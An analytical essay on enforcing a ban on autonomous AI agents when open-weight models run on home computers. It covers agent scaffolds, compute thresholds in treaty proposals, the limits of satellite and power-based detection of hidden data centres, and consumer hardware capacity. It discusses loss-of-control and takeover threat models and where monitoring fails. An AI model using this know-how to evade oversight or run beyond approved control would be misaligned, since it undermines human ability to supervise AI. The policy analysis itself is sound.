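# Local AI agents on consumer hardware and the enforcement of a ban on AI autonomy

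## What a ban on autonomous AI would forbid on a home computer

An autonomy ban forbids running artificial intelligence (AI) as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. People could still legally use AI as a tool, asking it a question or giving it a bounded task and then deciding for themselves what to do with the result. The idea of a ban comes mostly from people who worry about losing control of highly capable AI, and their plans focus on the few companies that build the largest models. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who has it and a good enough computer can run an agent at home without going through a company. A government that wanted to enforce the ban would have to find a way to reach those people too.

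### From a file of numbers to an agent

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers find good weights by training the network. They run it on data, score the output, adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody can simply read the resulting weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares the difficulty to that of discerning someone's thoughts by peering inside their brain. An inspector who opens a file of weights therefore learns roughly how big the model is, but very little about what its owner means to do with it.

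Inference means running a finished model, which takes in text and produces new text by multiplying and adding numbers. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, but a smaller model can run on consumer hardware, meaning the phones, laptops, gaming PCs and small servers that individuals can buy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. After downloading the weights, a person needs no account or internet connection to use the model.

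A language model on its own produces text but takes no actions, so *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count it as an agent. It becomes one when a scaffold is added, which can be a few lines of ordinary code that call the model in a loop and give it tools, memory and a goal.

```
# the model as a tool
answer = model(question)
show answer to the user

# the same model as an agent
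notes = [goal, list of tools]
repeat:
    reply = model(notes)
    if reply means "finished": stop
    result = run(reply)      # open a page, edit a file, send an email
    add reply and result to notes
```

Suppose the goal is to find a cheaper electricity tariff and switch to it. On the first pass, the model outputs a line of text meaning "open this comparison website". The text has no effect until the scaffold carries it out by fetching the page and adding its contents to the notes. On the second pass, the model has the page in its input and outputs the next command, perhaps to fill in a form. The loop continues until the model outputs that the job is done. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that Chan and colleagues describe, had the model write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action on every pass. Later scaffolds have better memory and error handling but still use this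 basic loop.

A local agent runs both the model and the scaffold on hardware the user controls. In a hybrid agent, the scaffold runs on the user's machine, but the line `model(notes)` sends every step over the internet to a company's servers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the language model a copilot and the agent an autopilot. This comparison works well as long as readers remember that the same file can serve as both.

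### The case for stopping at tools

Aguirre's essay is the most concrete argument for restricting AI to tools. It breaks artificial general intelligence, usually a vague term for human-level AI, into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks society can manage systems that are strong in one or two of these, and that the danger comes from systems that are strong in all three.

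Part of Aguirre's argument is that people can lose control of an AI even if it never disobeys. A chief executive or military commander whose rivals use fast, capable AI will feel pressure to use it too. Because the system works many times faster than they do, in ways they cannot follow, and its advice keeps turning out to be good, they end up simply approving what it proposes. Aguirre also argues that an autonomous system as good as human experts could help design its own successors, and that nobody could control the result any more than a fern could control General Motors. He thinks people would give up surprisingly little by stopping at tools, since scientists with powerful tools can do most of what autonomous AI promises. He grants that cures would come later and considers this a real loss, but people could still build autonomous AI once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may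 not get a second try if they rush.

Aguirre's argument alone gives little reason to forbid agents on a laptop. He concedes that autonomous AI at roughly the level of human experts might be manageable, and his most serious reasons for a ban apply to systems well beyond that level. His proposed caps on computation would apply to those who create, provide or host models and expressly exclude end users, and he would put a "weak" but general and autonomous personal assistant under lighter liability. Someone who wants to forbid agents on home computers needs a further premise. One possibility is that consumer hardware will eventually run far more capable systems, which Aguirre expects to become a problem for his caps. Another is that agents make misuse easier. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's performance depends less on its user's expertise, so a person with no training could attempt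 harmful projects that once took skilled people and a lot of time. The misuse argument is probably the stronger of the two for home users, because it does not depend on superhuman AI.

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy matters more here than his caps do. He says a system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. He contrasts this with "passive" AI, which must remain very limited in its ability to act alone even after modest modification. He would require approval before anyone trains a system that is strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a guarantee of safety before anyone deploys it.

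Aguirre lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as an example of a system without strong autonomy, although AutoGPT users were running it in the loop shown above. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was too unreliable as an agent to meet the definition. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. In Aguirre's example, a model that is 97% reliable per step completes a twenty-step task only about half the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds nine times in ten. On this reading, a more reliable model would meet the definition with the same scaffold.

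### A rule on conduct

Some laws forbid an object. An inspector who finds undeclared enriched uranium has found a violation that will still be there the next day. Other laws forbid certain conduct with a legal object. Drunk driving is illegal, for example, but owning a car is legal, and an inspector can't tell from a parked car whether its owner drove it drunk the night before.

A ban on AI autonomy would forbid a way of using a computer, much as drunk-driving laws forbid a way of using a car. A user can legally ask a model on a laptop to explain an electricity bill. If the user starts an agent loop a minute later, the same weights on the same processor become part of a banned agent. When the loop ends, the file of weights is identical to what it was before, because inference does not change it. The scaffold, the code that runs the loop, may still be on the disk, but it is poor evidence because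 it is ordinary code that a programmer can retype from memory, and much the same loop can summarise every document in a folder if it is given a different list of tools.

Lawmakers could try to make the ban apply to models again, rather than to their use, by borrowing Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform". But running a model in a loop takes only ten lines of code, which is easy. Read strictly, the phrase would outlaw every general model good enough to work reliably in a loop, including those people use only to ask questions, and so break the promise to leave tools legal. Aguirre writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" models with hobbled planning ability, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. If such models existed and stayed that way, a state could permit them and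 forbid the rest. But he also tells regulators to assume that people will strip any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and a limit on planning in a downloaded file looks removable. For open-weight models, then, lawmakers face a choice between banning many tools and policing how people use them.

### Where a tool stops and an agent starts

Policing conduct requires a boundary between what is permitted and what is forbidden, and the loop has no such boundary. A coding assistant might edit files, run tests and pause for the programmer's approval at every tenth step, which takes one extra line in the pseudocode. Changing the ten to a one means the programmer approves everything, which looks like using a tool, while changing it to a thousand leaves the assistant practically unsupervised.

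A legal limit on how many steps an agent can take without approval would be easy to write but nearly useless. Whoever writes the scaffold decides what counts as a step, and a single step can be a script that runs a thousand commands. Even nine steps are enough to delete a folder or send an email that nobody can take back. Aguirre's picture of the executive clicking "go ahead" also suggests that approval doesn't prove supervision.

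Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how closely someone has specified the system's behaviour, how directed it is at a goal, how directly it affects the world and how long a period it can work over. By these criteria, the coding assistant has less agency if the programmer has written detailed instructions and more if it can publish the code. This is a sensible way to describe a system, but a criminal court has to decide whether the system is banned or not. Kolt finds the same problem in private law. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether the agent must come back for consent, in which circumstances and how often, none of which can be determined from the instruction itself.

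Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AI systems by their autonomy. A system is in the low class if a person always makes the final choice, in the medium class if the system decides but a person can correct or cancel the decision, and in the high class if correction or cancellation is excluded or technically impossible. The coding assistant would be in the medium class, and arguably so would an agent that runs unattended all night, provided its owner could have reversed what it did. A test based on whether a human can intervene would allow nearly everything that a supporter of tool AI would want to stop. Regulators could instead test whether a human actually intervenes, but someone would then need to know what the user did at the computer.

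Other cases are just as hard to classify. A user might copy each command from a chat window and run it without reading it, and so carry out every step without supervising any of them. A timer might start a model each morning to summarise the night's email, which is a bounded task, but one that nobody requested that day. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) defines AI agents to include systems acting "according to preestablished rules", which could cover a simple bidding bot of the sort Aguirre considers least problematic. A more workable rule would probably require approval for certain kinds of action, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting data, rather than limit the number of steps. An enforcer would still have to find out whether anyone had approved the action.

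### Detecting, attributing, stopping

Enforcement involves three separate jobs. Detecting means establishing that an agent is running or has run. Attributing means linking the agent to a person. Stopping means ending the activity of the agent and any copies it has started.

A company that hosts a model is well placed to enforce a ban on autonomous AI. It receives the inputs, generates the outputs, can link both to a customer account, and can cut off access. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent's user from the deployer who operates the system and the compute provider who supplies the hardware. With a local agent, one person fills all three roles and would also be the suspect if the ban were broken. The only outside parties are the websites and services the agent uses, and each sees only its own dealings with the agent.

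The jobs can therefore succeed or fail separately. A website might block an agent without learning whose it was, and police might trace a fraud to a particular laptop a week after the program finished. Stopping an agent is complicated because it can start other agents to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues note the lack of methods for determining when it has done so. If the ban is meant to deter, late detection is tolerable as long as attribution succeeds often enough to frighten people, but identifying the culprit afterwards is of little use if the aim is to prevent a single catastrophic act.

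### What the law forbids now

No country appears to have a general ban on running AI as an agent. Kazakhstan came closest. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reports that an early 2025 draft of the country's AI law would have prohibited creating and releasing "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those outside their owner's control. The law passed in November 2025 without this ban. It prohibits functions such as manipulation and social scoring, and leaves highly autonomous systems to other legislation. According to Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control*, one of the deputies behind the law gave driverless transport as an example of such systems.

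The closest thing in the United States to a ban on autonomous AI is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, which would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends this to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human ones across many domains. The ban applies to the system itself and carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead oblige large platforms to admit authorised third-party agents on the same terms as a human user, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

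The European Union's AI Act prohibits particular uses of AI and places duties on "deployers". Article 2(10), in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts individuals from these duties when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. This exemption would normally cover a hobbyist's agent.

The laws that deal with the most advanced models bind the companies that make them. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers who train a model using computation above a very high threshold. It places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Someone who downloads finished weights and runs them in a loop has not trained a model, so the law does not apply to them.

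## Why data centres can be found and home computers are left out

Regulating whoever trains a model, as SB 53 does, has a practical advantage because training is the easiest stage for a government to see. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in a building with a large cooling plant and often its own electrical substation. A finished model can run as an agent on a single chip in a bedroom. The main plans for international limits on AI therefore concentrate on data centres and exempt consumer hardware. This exemption is fairly well justified if the aim is to stop people from creating more powerful models, but much less so if the aim is to stop them from running existing models as agents.

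### What makes training visible

Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Policy papers usually compare hardware with NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can compute as fast as 10,000 H100s, whichever chips it contains.

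An inspector checking whether someone is training a large model could track several things that training requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these by how specialised they are and how much room they take up. Training data and algorithms take up very little room. Electricity needs power stations, but most of it goes to other uses. High-end AI chips are bulky in large numbers and have few other uses, so an inspector can count them without looking into much unrelated activity. A finished model takes up little room, as training data does, and counting chips cannot show how many copies of it exist.

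The chips are also hard to make, and very few companies can do it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty that relies on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They report that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run, and which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that just three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

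Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that China's efforts to build its own supply chain complicate this, but they still think monitoring production is quite feasible. Some of the same factories make smartphone chips, so consumer hardware becomes hard to control only once the chips are in people's homes.

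A large training run also involves many people, while one person can run an agent at home. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. They doubt that these three would work for small deployments, because so few people need to know about them.

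### An agent against the thresholds

Most plans use these facts to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies. A home agent falls far below the usual thresholds.

A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose an agent runs on a model with 27 billion parameters and produces 40 tokens a second without stopping.

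```
per token:   2 × 27 × 10^9            = 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP
per second:  5.4 × 10^10 × 40         ≈ 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP
per day:     2.2 × 10^12 × 86,400     ≈ 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP
days needed to reach 10^24 FLOP       ≈ 5.4 million
```

By writing alone, the agent would need more than 14,000 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest threshold for a general ban on training in any of the main plans. A real agent also has to read web pages and its own notes, which takes about as much compute per token as writing. If it read a hundred tokens for each one it wrote, it would still need about 145 years.

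Training thresholds do not count the inference a local AI agent performs. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Inference does not optimise them, so the agent's total would stay at zero however long it ran.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numbers. The four are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). The table gives their figures, with approximate conversions into H100s.

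| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring for computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
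| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

Only the limits on speed could apply to inference. Aguirre intends his to cap how fast anyone may run a model, but the home agent would have to run about 46 million times faster to reach the speed he would ban. The agent also runs at only about 1/7,000 of the lowest speed limit in the table, MIRI's 16 H100s.

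Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use the amount of training computation as a proxy. Their ban starts a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed within this hardware limit could therefore train small models freely but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. The limit also had to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and very few individuals own 16 H100s.

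By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues write that it is not feasible to stop people from using these models, so their draft treaty instead limits any further training to 10²³ FLOP. This concession matters a great deal for agents because the treaty would hold back stronger models, but the existing ones would go on running wherever people had copied them.

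### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the limit falls, the first two tasks cost more but remain possible, because inspectors track each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Finding hidden chips becomes fundamentally harder, because smaller sites look more like other buildings and there are more buildings of that size to check.

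A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat. It uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out on a satellite image.

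With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the load falls to about one megawatt, which can be handled by air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and doesn't stand out from above, because it needs only ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units of a type that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to fix the cut-off precisely, but the result is consistent with what the cooling equipment would suggest.

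Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Investigators could plausibly check that many one by one, although they would also find smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which draw as much power around the clock. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centres at 0.1 megawatts and above, and millions of ordinary US businesses have comparable loads. An operator with a private generator would not appear in the records. Intercepting internet traffic helps little, because a training run's heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building.

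Using sales and ownership records, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though the sites it has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

These results assume that owners are not trying to hide their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate that satellites can find sites with 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. They also leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop inspectors before the technical ones do. The exact figure deserves little confidence,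 but it is much harder to dispute that larger sites are easier to find, since they have to shed more heat.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is well below the size at which the outward signs disappear. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For small sites, they suggest that domestic authorities could require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. These measures might work for equipment that costs half a million dollars.

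Detection by electricity use is much less promising for home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis, but their figures imply about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A gaming PC has less computing power than a single H100, so it would draw less electricity than a kettle.

### Why the plans exempt consumer chips

One precedent for leaving out home computers is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The case for exempting consumer chips depends on a similar difficulty and on what the plans are trying to prevent.

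Baker and colleagues cover only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because consumer hardware can match smaller numbers of AI chips. One hundred high-end gaming GPUs (graphics processors, which are also good at running AI models) have the same computing power as 33 H100 AI chips, measured in 8-bit integer operations per second. A government that wanted to know how people were using tens of AI chips would therefore also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming GPUs. In addition, inspectors often rely on random samples and estimates, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error.

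They suggest that the exemption could be an advantage because it limits the room for government overreach, but they also see a drawback, since it is not clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. Two of their methods, security features inside chips and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, might track even small uses of such a model. For this to work, the weights would have to stay encrypted and readable only by chips with the right controls, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model onto a chip without those controls.

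The draft treaty exempts gaming GPUs only in small numbers. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other uses if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. By Baker and colleagues' ratio, the treaty's declaration threshold of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 48 gaming GPUs, so someone who connected 50 gaming GPUs in a garage would have to declare them. The treaty would also have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but a single gaming GPU falls below that threshold too.

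The training limits would also allow a lot of training on a home computer. One gaming GPU would need almost a year of continuous training to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, so a hobbyist could spend weeks training a downloaded model to be a better agent without having to report it.

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the fullest case for exempting consumer chips. The guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what an AI chip had been doing or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie would attach one to each data-centre chip but probably not to gaming GPUs, even though they consider the best gaming GPUs not dramatically less powerful for AI and arguably better value. Their main worry is that someone might stockpile consumer chips to build a secret data centre. They think inspectors and intelligence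 agencies would quickly catch any state or large company that tried. There are probably too few gaming GPUs for a very large stockpile, and a buyer who took a larger share of them would be easier to notice. They also doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers.

None of this applies to a person with one GPU, whom they exempt for a separate reason. They accept that malicious people could run and adapt models on consumer chips, but they expect the threat to be small because the guarantees would protect the weights of powerful models, and such people would be unlikely to get hold of them. This premise is false for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Whether the exemption is safe then depends on how dangerous the downloadable models are, and the limits on data centres affect that only by holding back future releases.

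Aarne and Petrie would not restrict consumer chips even if small amounts of computing power turned out to be a serious threat. They would rely instead on police and intelligence agencies, with AI to help them. Recalling chips that people already own would be impractical, and controls on new ones would hardly hinder a criminal who could use an old one. This argument is better than the one about weights because it holds whichever models are available, but it should weaken over the years as old chips wear out and more demanding models appear.

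Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running. After that point, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which they warn "would require more invasive measures". They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They do propose foreign inspectors in data centres, restrictions on what scientists may study, and a halt that could last for decades. If they object to monitoring home computers even though they accept these measures, a government that wanted to do it would probably struggle to find support elsewhere.

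Their methods for data centres would not help much to enforce an autonomy ban either. One suggestion is to connect AI chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. Chips connected this way can still run existing models but cannot practically train large new ones. An inspector who found them running a model would conclude that the site was obeying the treaty, but to enforce an autonomy ban, the inspector would still have to work out whether the model was running as an agent or a chatbot.

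### How long the exemption can last

The plans can afford to ignore consumer chips while these are too weak to train a dangerous model. That will change if training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose that a training run now takes 16 H100s, or 48 gaming GPUs. After *t* years, the same result would take 48/3ᵗ gaming GPUs running for the same length of time. That is 16 after one year, about five after two, and a single one when

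3ᵗ = 48, so *t* = ln 48 / ln 3 ≈ 3.5 years.

How long the exemption lasts depends on how fast the requirement falls, but not enough to change the conclusion. The exemption would last about five and a half years if the requirement only halved each year, and less than two and a half if it fell fivefold each year. The calculation assumes that gaming GPUs get no faster, which lengthens these estimates. It also assumes that one GPU has enough memory for the job, which shortens them.

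Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump could undermine the treaty with little warning.

They propose restricting research into better training methods. They are reluctant to do this, but they expect that otherwise "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous" and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They think the restriction is workable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, far fewer people to monitor than everyone who owns a computer.

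Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computation or capability can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use it to develop countermeasures. This is a reasonable way to manage a changing danger if the defences arrive in time. But it does nothing to enforce a ban on agents, because it accepts that people will keep gaining abilities that only the leading companies have now.

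The threefold estimate applies to training, and the computation needed to run a finished model may fall at a different rate. A model that runs at home also doesn't have to be trained there. A company can train it in a monitored data centre, with every approval the treaty requires, and then publish the weights. The 27-billion-parameter agent needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second to produce its 40 tokens per second, which is less than 1% of a high-end gaming GPU's theoretical maximum. An autonomy ban therefore can't treat the three and a half years as a grace period, because home computers are already fast enough to run such an agent. Memory is usually the tighter limit.

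## What agents on phones, laptops and small servers can do

A model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory, and the processor has to read them again for every token the model generates. These two limits largely determine which models a person can run at home, and a one-line calculation is enough to estimate each.

### Memory and speed

Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation means storing them with fewer bits, which makes the file much smaller but the model somewhat less accurate. People who run models at home commonly use about 4 bits per parameter.

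```
bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

27 billion parameters at 16 bits:   54 GB
27 billion parameters at 4 bits:    13.5 GB
1 trillion parameters at 4 bits:    500 GB
```

A running agent needs more memory than this. The model keeps a cache of the text it has processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each new token, and the cache grows with the text. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Somala and Emberson, 2025) assumes about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens, 2 GB for other software, and slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, as is typical of real model files. On these assumptions, an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters. Its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090, can hold one of about 40 billion.

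An agent's instructions and notes easily exceed 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, Somala and Emberson's cache would take about 16 GB, leaving the RTX 4090 room for only 11 billion parameters. Newer models seem to need less memory for the cache. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka (2026) measured the memory use of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The download is 22 GB, and the model used up to 30 GB of memory on inputs of about 50,000 words, so the cache and everything else took roughly 8 GB.

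Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the processor can read from memory. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight the model uses.

```
tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

27 billion parameters, all used (13.5 GB per token)
    laptop, 273 GB per second:       at most 20 tokens per second
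    RTX 5090, 1,792 GB per second:   at most 133 tokens per second

26 billion parameters, 4 billion used (2 GB per token)
    laptop, 273 GB per second:       at most 136 tokens per second
```

The laptop has Apple's M4 Pro chip, and the last line describes Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind. Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model, in which part of the network consists of many separate blocks and only a few are used for each token. Its name gives the total number of parameters, 26 billion, and the number active for each token, 4 billion. All 26 billion must be in memory because the next token may use different blocks, but the processor reads less than a sixth of them for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

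In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, the programmer Simon Couch (2026) reports that Gemma ran at 53 tokens per second on such a laptop. That is well below the ceiling, which ignores the cache and all other overheads, but slightly faster than the about 44 tokens per second that customers got from Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Models read faster than they write because the processor can process many input tokens in each pass over the weights. Couch's laptop read about 690 tokens per second, so a 5,000-token set of instructions took 7 seconds the first time, and a fiftieth of a second once it was cached. Reading speed matters because agents read far more than they write. In one run that Raschka logged, the scaffold sent the model about 578,000 tokens and got 4,500 back.

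Speed matters much less when an agent runs overnight than when someone is waiting for it. Even at 20 tokens per second, a model can write more than half a million tokens in eight hours. Limited memory is harder to work around. An owner can keep some of the weights outside the GPU's own memory or quantise them below 4 bits, but Somala and Emberson note that these methods usually reduce speed or quality a lot.

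### What each machine can hold

The table gives a reasonable choice of model for each kind of machine in late 2026. Developers release small models so often that a better one may already exist for any of the first three rows.

| Machine | Memory | Model | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | Granite 4.2 8B | 4 GB |
| Good laptop | 48 GB | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 17.5 GB |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the GPU | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B or Gemma 4 31B | 15.5 to 17.5 GB |
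| Small server | 256 GB | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 199 GB |
| Sixteen H100s | 1,280 GB | Amazon Ergo (1.1 trillion, 55 billion active) | 550 GB |

It is doubtful that a phone can run an agent well. Granite, a model from IBM, would fit in memory beside the operating system, but agents need long inputs, and the cache for those inputs would take up memory that the rest of the phone needs. If the phone's memory delivers 60 GB per second, the model could write at most 15 tokens per second. Power is another problem. When Couch tried Granite with its full reasoning switched on, the computer's battery drained even while plugged in. Those tests did not involve a phone, so the most one can say is that a basic agent on a good phone looks possible but unpleasant to use.

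An Apple laptop can run models of about the same size as a gaming PC can. The PC's GPU has its own fast memory but not much of it, while the laptop's processor and graphics chip share a larger pool. The gaming PC is faster, so it can run a dense model such as Gemma 4 31B at a comfortable speed. Raschka says Qwen3.6 needs 30 to 40 GB of memory, which is more than most people's laptops have. A laptop with 16 GB would need a smaller model, such as Granite.

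A small server adds less capability than its size suggests. Epoch AI published scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 146.1, while the 35-billion-parameter model from the same generation scored 144.9 with about an eleventh of the parameters. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models are hard to tell apart. Kimi K2.6, a far larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

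Models of that size need a cluster. MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, or 1,280 GB in total. That is enough for Ergo, currently the strongest American open-weight model, even at 8 bits per parameter. It is not quite enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model overall, which Kimi's announcement calls "3T-class". That means about three trillion parameters, or 1,500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The model would fit at 3 bits, with some loss of quality.

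Half a million dollars' worth of chips is not consumer hardware, but a company, a criminal group or a few wealthy hobbyists could afford it. The exemption is also based on computing speed, whereas memory usually limits inference. Couch's laptop has 60% as much memory as an H100 but only a small fraction of its speed. An owner willing to run a very large model slowly could therefore assemble a lot of memory while staying well below the threshold.

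### Tests on agentic work

A model that fits in memory may still be useless as an agent. Couch has tested this with the same small job since December 2025. A scaffold puts the model in a folder of code in the programming language R, where it has to move some lines out of one function into a new one. The model must find the lines, write the new function and replace the old code with a call to it. Automated tests then check whether the program still works. Each model gets ten attempts.

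| Date | Models | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Qwen 3 14B, GPT OSS 20B, Mistral 3.1 24B | 0 each |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 9 each |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 8 |
| September 2026 | Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 3B, LFM 2.5 2.6B, Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0 each |

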